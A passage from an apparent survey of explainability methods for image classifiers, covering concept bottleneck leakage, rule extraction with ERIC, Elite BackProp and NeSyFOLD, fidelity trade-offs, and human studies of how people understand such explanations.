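
The 2022 method learns the definitions instead of requiring an ontology. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, people labelled 800 images for 11 concepts, and the researchers kept only the concepts that the mapping networks predicted with at least 90% accuracy, according to a review by Fulde (2023). A learning program designed to favour short definitions then explained the main network's answers in terms of those concepts. For type A, it found "a war train or an empty train", which matches the true definition.

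The table shows how fidelity changed with the concepts on offer.

| Concepts | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 11 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Only concepts about whole trains | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Only concepts about wagons | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Five insufficient concepts | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

With the five insufficient concepts, the program's definition of type A covered every train, so it explained nothing. Fidelity averaged 72.6% across 20 random sets of five concepts. Low fidelity is therefore a useful sign that something is missing, but insufficient concepts don't always lower it. Network B's fidelity remained at 92.5% with concepts that could not fully define its class.

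Another experiment tested whether the definitions describe the network or only the data. The researchers modified the images so that one class had two equally correct definitions, and trained 50 networks on them. When they learned the definition from the images' correct labels, they always got the same one, because the labels are the same for every network. When they used the mapping networks, the definitions varied, and no type accounted for more than 42% of the networks. This suggests that mapping networks detect real differences in what each network encodes. Comparing the definitions' answers with the network's could not have revealed these differences, because both definitions lead to the same answers. But mapping networks, like TCAV's linear classifiers, don't show whether a network uses what it encodes.

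### Relations from a knowledge graph

Labelling hundreds of images for every concept takes time, and someone has to decide which relations to consider. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN*, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo (2024) take the concept labels and the relations from existing collections. They name a ResNet-152's kernels with Network Dissection, then look up how the named concepts are related in a knowledge graph, a large database of facts such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle".

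For each image, the researchers take the ten most active kernels in the last convolutional layer. A linear classifier also selects the ten most useful kernels for each class. The knowledge graph supplies candidate relations between these concepts. To check a candidate, they find photographs that people have labelled with the same relation and run them through the network. If the kernels for both concepts are among the ten most active, the researchers take this as a sign that the network has learned the relation.

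Few candidate relations passed. For a collection of photographs of 40 human activities, only 8% of the 339 candidates passed more than once. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 2% of 137 did. In the example of someone riding a bike, only one of the class's three candidates remained, "a wheel is part of a bicycle".

Even passing the check is weak evidence that the network has learned how two concepts are related. A network with one kernel for wheels and another for bicycles would activate both whenever it saw a bicycle, even if it hadn't learned that a wheel is part of a bicycle. The check shows only that the two concepts occur together, and the relation "part of" comes from the knowledge graph. Rabold and colleagues, by contrast, calculate "above" from positions in the network's own activation maps.

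The relations also don't predict a class, so they have no fidelity to measure. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo do report how often an image's relations include at least one of those for its class. The rate was high for "riding a bike" and low for "reading", but they acknowledge that a low rate could come from either poor kernel names or the network. The doctoral thesis *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (Ferreira dos Santos, 2025) extends the approach to rules.

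### Building the concepts into the network

With all of these methods, researchers have to show that the concepts are the ones the network uses. A concept bottleneck model, which bases its prediction only on named concepts, is supposed to make this unnecessary. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee X-rays and bird photographs, where its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. A user can correct a concept, for example by changing "bone spur" from present to absent, and see how the prediction changes.

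People supply the concepts. The final step, from concepts to classes, can be a weighted sum or something closer to a rule set. *Neuro Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* describes Logic Explained Networks, which produce logical formulas for their own predictions and can also explain those of another network.

Fidelity can still matter here, even though it may seem irrelevant, as with ProtoPNet. The final step usually receives graded values, which can carry more information than the concept names suggest, a problem known as leakage.

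Suppose a model gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A reader sees a red wing in both cases, but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the model learns the concepts and the classes together, training can favour such differences because they improve classification accuracy. The reader would then believe that the wing's colour explains the answer, when the value also encodes something else, such as the shape of the beak.

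Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to decide whether handwritten digits other than 4 and 5 were odd or even, using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image, so correct concept values would have been useless and the model should have been right about half the time. It did considerably better when the concept values were graded.

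A simple fix is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the final step. This is the same binarisation that lowers ERIC's accuracy, but here it removes information that the reader was never meant to have. Rounding doesn't rule out leakage entirely, because a long list of wrong yes-or-no values could still carry a hidden signal. It also lowers accuracy if the named concepts are not enough to identify the class.

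Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez addressed this loss in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They kept the yes-or-no values but let the prediction of each concept depend on the others, because concepts such as wing colour and tail colour often go together. They also added a side channel of unnamed units to carry information that the concepts did not cover. Their models were about as accurate as those that leaked, and predicted the concepts much more accurately. However, part of each decision may now depend on units that nobody can interpret, although the reader at least knows which part.

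## How much fidelity do short rule-sets cost?

ERIC loses information when it binarises the kernels, replaces the dense layers and limits the length of its rules. These losses tend to grow when a task has more classes that are similar to each other. Later methods have produced much shorter rule-sets with higher fidelity, but mostly by changing the network they explain.

### Where the information goes

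Binarisation reduces the 25,088 numbers from VGG16's last pooling step to 512 yes-or-no values, and what survives depends on the threshold. The kernel in the earlier example had norms of 2, 4, 7 and 11, which have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.39. Three methods would set different thresholds for it:

| Threshold | Value | Images for which the kernel is active |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERIC) | 6 | 3 and 4 |
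| 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation (NeSyFOLD) | 5.97 | 3 and 4 |
| Mean + standard deviation (Elite BackProp) | 9.39 | 4 |

With the highest threshold, an active kernel reliably indicates a strong response. But three images with norms from 2 to 7 now all count as "not active", so that label is weaker evidence that the pattern is missing.

The dense layers add up graded responses, and a sum can take many rules to express. Suppose a network classifies a scene as a street if at least three of five kernels are active. Expressing this takes 10 rules, one for each choice of three kernels, with 30 conditions in total. "At least five of nine" takes 126 rules and 630 conditions. ERIC's rule-sets for three road scenes had between 127 and 197 conditions, so they could only roughly approximate a vote among many kernels. Tree depth is a further limit, because a rule from a tree of depth 5 can include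 at most six kernels.

It is hard to tell how much fidelity is lost to binarisation and how much to the rules. One could separate the two by training new dense layers on the binarised kernels, without any rules. Any fidelity these layers lost would be due to binarisation, and any further loss would come from the rules. Townsend and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Ten rooms are harder than 43 traffic signs

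The first ERIC experiments used three classes at a time. Townsend, Kudla and colleagues extended them to larger tasks in *On the Explainability of Convolutional Layers for Multi-Class Problems* (2022). Padalkar and colleagues reproduced the results in a 2023 paper on an early version of NeSyFOLD:

| Images | Classes | ERIC's fidelity | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 2 | 89% | 12 | 52 |
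| Rooms | 3 | 82% | 25 | 118 |
| Rooms | 5 | 65% | 36 | 171 |
| Rooms | 10 | 39% | 42 | 208 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 93% | 86 | 413 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 73% | 125 | 626 |

Some of the drop for rooms comes from the growing number of classes, because a random guess agrees with the network half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. Rescaling fidelity so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives 0.78, 0.73, 0.56 and 0.32 for the four room tasks, which is a smaller but still large drop.

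The number of classes cannot be the main cause, however, since ERIC reached 93% on ten digits and 73% on 43 traffic signs. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that the kernels learn poor representations of the ten rooms because the photographs have few distinct edges, while signs have clear ones. The networks' uncertainty probably matters too. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, the networks were 98% accurate on traffic signs but only 70% on the ten rooms, which include offices, home offices, conference rooms and waiting rooms. If a network scores "office" only slightly above "home office", losing a little information can change its answer.

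### Elite BackProp

Many kernels in an ordinary CNN respond to much the same thing. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi say in *Elite BackProp* (2021) that this redundancy makes rule-sets longer. Their method trains the network to rely on a small "elite" of K kernels for each class.

During training, the algorithm keeps a running total of each kernel's average activation on images of each class. The K kernels with the highest totals for a class form its elite. For every image, the algorithm then adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

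penalty = λ × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

A₁ is the first kernel's average activation for the image, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight w is zero for elite kernels. For any other kernel, it is the kernel's total for the class divided by the total of the lowest-ranked elite kernel.

Suppose K is 2 and four kernels have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "street". The first two are the elite. The third has a weight of 60 / 80 = 0.75 and the fourth a weight of 8 / 80 = 0.1. If both have an activation of 2 for a street image, they add 1.5 and 0.2 to the sum. The penalty is heaviest for kernels whose totals fall just below the elite's. A kernel can belong to the elite of several classes, so the same tree detector can be in the elite for both forest roads and highways.

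Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of road scene and on six kinds of animal from the Pascal collection. They extracted rules with a decision tree and averaged the results over three runs:

| Images | Training | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Distinct symbols | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Ordinary | 87.5% | 82.4% | 44 | 56 |
| Roads | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 89.9% | 12 | 36 |
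| Animals | Ordinary | 86.5% | 57.7% | 54 | 63 |
| Animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 72.7% | 26 | 32 |

Fidelity rose while the number of symbols fell, so the usual trade-off between them depends partly on how the network stores information.

Sparse activations alone don't guarantee rules that are both short and faithful. On the road scenes, another method made activations almost as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but its rules had a fidelity of only 84.4%. On the animals, a method that keeps only the strongest activations in the layer came close to Elite BackProp's fidelity, at 71.2%, but its rules needed 48 symbols instead of 26. Elite BackProp's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs few symbols, and this advantage shrinks as K grows.

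A rule-set with few symbols can still be long. Kasioumis and colleagues don't report the total number of conditions, but 36 rules from a tree about six levels deep could contain up to roughly 200. A reader would need to understand only 12 kernels but might still have many conditions to read.

The rules also describe the retrained network, not the original one. Someone who can replace their network loses no accuracy by doing so, since accuracy rose slightly in both tests. But a hospital that wants to know why its current system missed a diagnosis would learn little from the rules of its replacement. In one example, a kernel responded to trees, roads and cyclists before Elite BackProp and only to trees afterwards. The new kernel is easier to name, but someone investigating the old network might have wanted to know that the kernel responded to all three.

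### Rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD binarises kernels much as ERIC does, but learns its rules with a different algorithm, FOLD-SE-M. FOLD-SE-M produces default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. The standard example is that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin.

FOLD-SE-M learns each rule for "forest road" by adding one condition at a time so that the rule covers many forest roads and few other scenes. If the rule still covers some other scenes, the algorithm swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the unwanted scenes, which becomes an exception to the first rule. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. One setting limits how many wrong images the default part of a rule may cover for each correct one, and another sets the smallest number of training images a rule may cover.

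The rules are also in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the class. Each rule can therefore leave out conditions that would only exclude cases covered by earlier rules. In a decision tree, every rule repeats all the tests on its path from the top.

Padalkar and colleagues published a rule-set for desert roads, driveways and forest roads that has 16 conditions and is 83% accurate. ERIC's rule-set for the same classes had 171 conditions and was 82% accurate. The shorter rule-set follows, with the exceptions written into the rules that use them. Each numbered label stands for one kernel.

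| Order | Conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trees2 and no house4, unless there is house3-building1 without trees3 | Forest road |
| 2 | house5-building2 | Driveway |
| 3 | No trees1, unless there is house1 without ground1-road1 | Desert road |
| 4 | trees3, but no house2 and no trees2 | Forest road |
| 5 | No house5-building2 and no road2 | Driveway |
| 6 | No road2 | Forest road |

The list is short but easy to misread. The exception in rule 1 applies only when trees3 is inactive, so an image that activates both trees3 and house3-building1 can still count as a forest road. Padalkar and colleagues translate the rule as "trees and no houses or buildings", which omits this condition.

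They also describe rule 6 as a way to catch unusual forest roads that the earlier rules missed, but as printed it can never apply. It requires an image without road2, but rule 2 has already classified such an image as a driveway if it has house5-building2, and rule 5 has done so if it doesn't. Measuring a rule-set's size by its number of conditions leaves out the effort of keeping track of which cases earlier rules have excluded.

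The 2023 paper also describes a way to shorten rule-sets without retraining the network. The method groups kernels with similar activation maps and treats each group as one symbol. For five kinds of room, this cut the rule-set size from 131 to 83, and fidelity rose from 67% to 68%. For traffic signs, the size fell from 418 to 320 and fidelity rose from 75% to 76%. However, the automatic labelling did not yet work for groups.

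### Is NeSyFOLD more accurate than ERIC?

In the 2024 version of the paper, Padalkar and colleagues report that NeSyFOLD has higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC on every dataset they compared. They could not run ERIC because its code is proprietary, so they copied its results from the earlier papers. The accuracy comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods were applied to different networks. For the road scenes, Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch, while Padalkar and colleagues started from one pretrained on ImageNet.

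Comparing each rule-set with its own network gives a fairer picture:

| Classes | Method | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Loss in points | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | ERIC | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 127 |
| Desert, forest, street | NeSyFOLD | 96% | 92% | 4 | 26 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | ERIC | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 176 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | NeSyFOLD | 89% | 79% | 10 | 60 |

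On the second task, NeSyFOLD's rules are more accurate than ERIC's, but they lose slightly more accuracy relative to their own network. NeSyFOLD's clear advantage on both tasks is its smaller rule-sets. Adding Elite BackProp reduced their sizes further, to 7 and 23, and lowered accuracy by about one point.

The average fidelities are also misleading. Padalkar and colleagues give 70% for ERIC and 78% for NeSyFOLD, but ERIC's average leaves out the two road tasks, for which nobody had published its fidelity. NeSyFOLD's average includes its scores on these tasks, 94% and 83%. On the five tasks with figures for both methods, ERIC averages 70% and NeSyFOLD 73%.

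The earlier paper's results were less favourable, with NeSyFOLD's fidelity at 91% on handwritten digits, compared with 93% for ERIC, and 23% on the ten rooms, compared with 39%. The room result varied so much between runs that the method probably failed completely in some of them. The 2024 comparison doesn't include the digits. For the ten rooms, the researchers learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently, and fidelity rose to 46%. Leaving out doubtful images is sensible, but nobody knows how ERIC would have performed with the same selection.

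### Training kernels to be on or off

Elite BackProp leaves fewer kernels to binarise, but their responses are still graded. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify binarisation after training as the root cause of the lost accuracy. They introduce a loss function that pushes kernel responses towards 0 or 1 during training, so rounding them afterwards changes little.

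The method assigns a few kernels to each class. For every image, a kernel's target is 1 if it is assigned to the image's class and 0 otherwise. The method subtracts each kernel's threshold from its norm, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and penalises that number's distance from the target.

With NeSyFOLD's threshold of 5.97, the logistic function turns the same four norms, 2, 4, 7 and 11, into about 0.02, 0.12, 0.74 and 0.99. Suppose the kernel belongs to "street" and only images 3 and 4 show streets. Image 3 has the largest penalty because 0.74 is furthest from its target, so training mainly strengthens the kernel's response to this image. Without this training, an image near the threshold would lose the most information in rounding.

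The researchers tried five versions of this training and compared them with NeSyFOLD and Elite BackProp on seven tasks. The averages were:

| Training | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Ordinary training first, then the new loss on the strongest kernels | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| New loss from the start, strongest kernels | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
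| New loss from the start, random kernels | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| New loss only, random kernels | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| New loss without thresholds, random kernels | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

The version with random kernels had the best balance of fidelity and size. Compared with Elite BackProp, it raised fidelity by seven points and roughly halved the size of the rule-set, without making the network less accurate. This supports the view that binarisation causes much of the loss, though not all of it, because fidelity on the ten rooms was still only 63%.

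The first of the five versions is the closest to explaining an existing network. It starts with 50 epochs of ordinary training, then builds on the kernels that have become strongest. Its fidelity was no better than Elite BackProp's. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that kernels learned in ordinary training may be a poor starting point for the new loss. This version also had half as many epochs with the loss, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to expect that the method can make a finished network easier to explain.

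When the network was trained with the new loss alone, its dense layers never learned to classify, so it was right on only 26% of the images. The rules were right on 79%, and fidelity was 24%. The rules are a useful classifier here, but they don't explain the network's answers, as Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge when they call the result a stand-alone model.

These short rule-sets also have a less obvious drawback. The loss trains each assigned kernel to be active for every image of its class. Some streets are empty, so a "crowd" kernel would not meet this target, and training pushes it to respond to streets in general. ERIC's kernels, by contrast, distinguished streets with walls, cars or crowds. If a kernel responds to all streets and nothing else, the rule "kernel active, so street" can be short, accurate and faithful but explain almost nothing, because the convolutional layers have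 already classified the image.

The published examples suggest that training doesn't go quite this far. Padalkar and colleagues looked at the top kernels for three kinds of room and found that the bathroom kernels responded to toilets and sinks, and the bedroom kernels to beds. However, for each class and version, they showed only the three images that most strongly activated one kernel. A bathroom kernel could respond to a toilet in those images and to tiles or a shower curtain in others.

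### Rules for a vision transformer

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the same idea to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates the numbers for each patch using information from all the others. It has no convolutional kernels of the kind ERIC needs.

Padalkar and Gupta replaced the layer that outputs class scores with a layer of 128 units. Training encourages images of the same class to activate similar units, pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, and keeps most units inactive. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over the units, and these rules determine the predicted class.

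On the same seven tasks, the rules had an average size of 12 and were 98% accurate on average, compared with 93% for a standard vision transformer. On the ten rooms, the rules were 94% accurate and the transformer 76%. The gain probably comes from the new training, not the rules. The comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a model with an ordinary output layer on the same 128 units.

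The paper reports no fidelity figure. There is also nothing to measure the rules' fidelity against, because the modified network has no class output of its own and the standard transformer is a different network.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules with one condition each were 99% accurate. The first classifies an image with a bed as a bedroom. If there is no bed, the second classifies an image without a "water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range" as a bathroom. Otherwise, the third classifies an image with a refrigerator as a kitchen. Padalkar and Gupta found that only the bed unit had a clear meaning and that the other two responded to mixtures of features, so their labels may be misleading.

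### If the explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to any after-the-fact explanation of such networks, because an explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin argues that people should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop, is one attempt to do this for images.

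*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly questions whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate. But it treats image classification on the internet as low-stakes, so the objection matters more for reading chest X-rays than for sorting holiday photographs.

The objection clearly applies to ERIC. Its rules for three kinds of room have a fidelity of 82%, so they give a different answer from the network on almost one image in five. A user can at least identify these images by comparing the two answers. The system could show a rule only when the answers agree and otherwise report that no explanation is available. That would avoid the most obvious errors, but the images left without an explanation would often be the difficult ones, where a user needs one most.

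Another response is to use the rules themselves to make the decision, as NeSyFOLD can. Fidelity to the old output layers then no longer matters, and the best of the 2025 training methods loses only about three points of accuracy. Rudin's objection still partly applies, because the convolutional layers remain a black box, and with the shortest rule-sets they may determine most of the decision.

Townsend and colleagues defend post hoc extraction for a different reason. Rules from an unconstrained network could reveal a pattern that a network built around familiar concepts would never learn. Their "TreesMisc" kernel might be an example.

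This argument works well for research, where a scientist can tolerate rules that are sometimes wrong because any pattern found in them can be tested on new data. It is weaker when someone has to justify a particular decision, and Townsend and colleagues themselves say that a network designed to be explainable may be preferable when accountability is a priority. There is also little evidence of new discoveries. Nobody has shown that "TreesMisc" represents a real regularity rather than a mixture of several patterns.

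### Same answers, different reasons

Rudin's objection concerns the images on which the rules and the network disagree, but the rules can also be misleading where the two agree.

Suppose a network relies only on parked cars to recognise streets, and its test set has 50 streets with parked cars and 50 other scenes without them. Crowds appear in 49 of the streets and in one of the other scenes. A rule learner that picks the "crowd" kernel will produce the rule "if crowd, then street", which agrees with the network on 98 of the 100 images even though the dense layers don't use that kernel.

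Redundant kernels make this kind of mistake more likely, because rules based on any of them will have similar fidelity. Elite BackProp may help by reducing the number of redundant kernels, but it cannot separate two things that almost always appear together in the photographs.

If someone edited the crowds out of the photographs and left the cars, the network would still recognise all 50 streets but the rule would recognise none, so fidelity would fall from 98% to 50%. Townsend et al. and Padalkar et al. measured fidelity only on unedited photographs, where a rule about crowds can look as good as one about cars.

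## Do people understand these explanations?

If a person misreads a rule, it won't help them understand the network, even if its fidelity is high. Counting the conditions in a rule-set is an easy way to estimate its readability, but it doesn't test whether people understand the rules.

Tests with people can measure whether they understand what an explanation implies for a particular case, whether they can use it to predict the network's answer, or whether it helps them trust the network when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. People can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, someone can apply a rule correctly even though the network doesn't follow it, or predict the network's answer without noticing that the answer is wrong.

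### Rules about aliens

Padalkar and colleagues justify using rule-set size as their measure by citing *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In that study, which did not involve images, the researchers wrote rules by hand about which foods imaginary aliens like, or which medicines would treat them, so that nobody could answer from existing knowledge. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

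Participants saw a rule-set, a dictionary of terms and some facts about an alien. They had three tasks: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, checking one already given, and deciding whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one of the facts changed.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, but analysed the answers of only 367. All but six of the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logic.

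The table shows estimates of how much longer correct answers took at the top of each tested range than at the bottom. Each estimate is the published effect of one step multiplied by the number of steps.

| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, food | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 rules | 9 seconds | 8 seconds | In one of the two domains |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each rule's outcome | 7 seconds | 5 seconds | In one of the two domains |
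| From 1 to 5 newly defined concepts | 24 seconds | 24 seconds | In both |
| Defining a concept separately instead of writing it out in the rule | 13 seconds | 8 seconds | In both |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of each relevant condition | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | In neither |

New concepts slowed people down most, partly because of the study's design. Participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skim rules that didn't apply.

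None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. Their longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), describes pilot studies in which time limits greatly reduced accuracy and people guessed when time was running out. A busy doctor might therefore make mistakes with explanations that only slowed these participants down.

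The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, asking whether a changed fact would change the answer reduced the odds of a correct response by about 76% for medicines and 82% for food, compared with asking for a recommendation. The same type of question arises with image classifiers, for example "would it still be a street without the crowd?"

The study supports counting conditions only indirectly. Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules and the length of their outcomes, but not the number of conditions, because people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant terms. Each of ERIC's and NeSyFOLD's final rules has just one outcome, a class, so only the result for the number of rules applies to them. ERIC had 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets. At about 1.1 seconds per rule, cutting that list to ten would save a reader about 16 seconds per question,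 assuming the trend continues well beyond the ten rules tested.

### What a count leaves out

NeSyFOLD's rules may take longer to understand because its algorithm gives each exception a name, such as "ab1", and defines it in another rule. Lage and colleagues' participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when concepts were defined separately like this. Counting conditions may miss this difficulty, since the name adds only one. Exceptions are also easy to get wrong. When Padalkar and colleagues translated one of their own rules into English, they left out a condition from its exception.

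The order of the rules doesn't affect the count either. Lage and colleagues used decision sets, in which a reader can consider each rule separately. They cite work by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people were faster and more accurate at describing how a model decides when they had decision sets rather than ordered lists. NeSyFOLD produces ordered lists, so its rules may be harder to use than their size suggests. It could therefore lose some of its advantage over ERIC's longer rule-sets, though neither study compared the two.

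Padalkar and colleagues argue that a long rule-set is less of a problem for an expert checking one image, because a program called s(CASP) can trace which rules led to that prediction, so the expert doesn't have to read the whole list. This seems reasonable, but they didn't test it with readers. Tracing one prediction also doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network treats a whole class.

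Kliegr collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules learned from data and found limited evidence that people misunderstand "and". In a rule, "crowd and wall" requires both, but in everyday English "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other. There was stronger evidence that people pay too little attention to sample size, so they may give a rule based on a few images as much weight as one based on hundreds. ERIC's published rules don't show how many images each one covers, so even a careful reader could not correct for this.

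Lage and colleagues did not vary the number of negated conditions, so their results don't show how much harder "no grass" is to use than "grass". Rules from image classifiers often use negation, and their symbols are much less clear than the terms in the aliens' dictionary. One NeSyFOLD rule for forest roads requires "trees3" but no "trees2", which looks like "trees and no trees". The rule makes sense only to someone who knows how the two kernels differ, and the labels don't explain that.

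Layout also affects how easily people can use the same logic. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, which list combinations of conditions alongside their outcomes, with binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and they preferred them.

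A table is practical only if there are few symbols. With Elite BackProp, NeSyFOLD used about six kernels to tell desert roads, forest roads and streets apart, so a table of every combination would have about 64 rows. ERIC's rules for the same classes use up to 33 kernels, which would take more than eight billion rows, though merging rows with the same outcome would shorten the table. The best format may also depend on the task. The 2011 experiment used credit scoring, and Lage and colleagues mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

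Researchers disagree even about whether simpler rules are better. Lage and colleagues list one study in which longer models were harder to follow and others in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the common assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable, focusing on how plausible people find rules. In his thesis, however, Kliegr concludes that making rules more concise could reduce many of the biases he studied.

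These views are compatible, because a short rule such as "people and no grass, so street" can be easy to apply but hard to believe. Plausibility is a risky goal when explaining a network, though, because a longer rule that mentions buildings and pavements might convince more people even if the network responds only to crowds.

### How many concepts can people handle?

Unlike the aliens, photographs don't come with a list of facts, so someone who wants to apply "crowd and no grass" to a photograph first has to decide whether it shows a crowd and whether it shows any grass. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people do this with explanations that add up weighted concepts.

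The experiment had 125 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk and divided into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked every concept as present or absent, while the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

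| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, so the concepts helped, but hardly more than the examples did. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the groups had about 31 people each, the 4.8-point gap between the 8-concept group and the examples group could easily be due to chance.

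For the three concept groups, the last column shows the class with the highest score according to the concepts participants marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels gave the same class as the network, so someone who marked every concept as labelled would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points comes from differences between what people saw and how the photographs were labelled.

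This also makes the experiment an easier test of explanations than real use, where an explanation is sometimes wrong about the network even if its reader makes no mistakes.

Errors in recognising concepts could affect rules more than weighted sums. Missing a concept with a small weight may not change which class scores highest, but a rule fails if any of its conditions is false. If a reader judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging all five conditions in a typical ERIC rule correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The reader might still reach the right class by luck or through another rule, but may not know which rule applied.

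ERIC adds another difficulty, because a reader who sees a small patch of grass in a photograph can't tell whether the "grass" kernel has crossed its threshold.

In a second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how often each explanation matched the network. 28% of participants chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Some wanted as few concepts as possible, and others wanted the most correct explanation.

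Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects what participants preferred, not the most they could handle. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, while predictions stayed about the same up to 32, and no one was asked to apply an explanation with 64 concepts. The participants also had little experience with machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that developers looking for a fault in a network may accept a longer explanation if it is more accurate.

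People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to how well an explanation works. According to the same paper, earlier research found that people prefer concepts to heat maps or example images because concepts resemble how people explain things. But the paper's own participants predicted the network's answers about equally well from concepts and from examples, and they spent less time on the examples.

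### Seeing what the network relies on

In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues asked people to work out what the network relied on, rather than to predict its answer. The photographs came from the experiment with captions, where the researchers had approximate evidence of whether the object or the caption mattered more.

Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw results from one of two networks and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their saliency maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

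The workers identified the more important of the two features only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If all 300 judgments count equally, this is 156 correct answers, six more than expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers saw no significant difference or rated the wrong feature as more important. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct feature, the other kind did not. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

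This result is good evidence against using these saliency maps to decide whether an object or a caption matters more to the network. It doesn't show that people understand TCAV, because no comparable group saw TCAV scores. Such a group would probably have done well, since the task would only require finding the higher of two numbers. A harder and more useful test would ask people what happens to the network's answer when the caption is removed. Someone who takes a score of 1 to mean a strong effect could easily get this wrong.

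A larger study suggests that results for one task may not carry over to another. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. These methods show how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. How much a method helped people understand the AI system varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues conclude that people need different kinds of information, not just better versions of these methods.

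Mutahar and Miller's test of TreeICE gives some reason for optimism about rules over concepts. People predicted a bird classifier's answers more accurately from TreeICE's decision trees than from weighted sums, although the trees had lower fidelity in the researchers' wider tests. A slightly less faithful explanation can therefore be more useful if people find it easier to apply. But TreeICE shows example pictures at each node, so users compare images instead of interpreting labels such as "trees3". Its success may not extend to rules made only of words.

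### Trusting wrong answers

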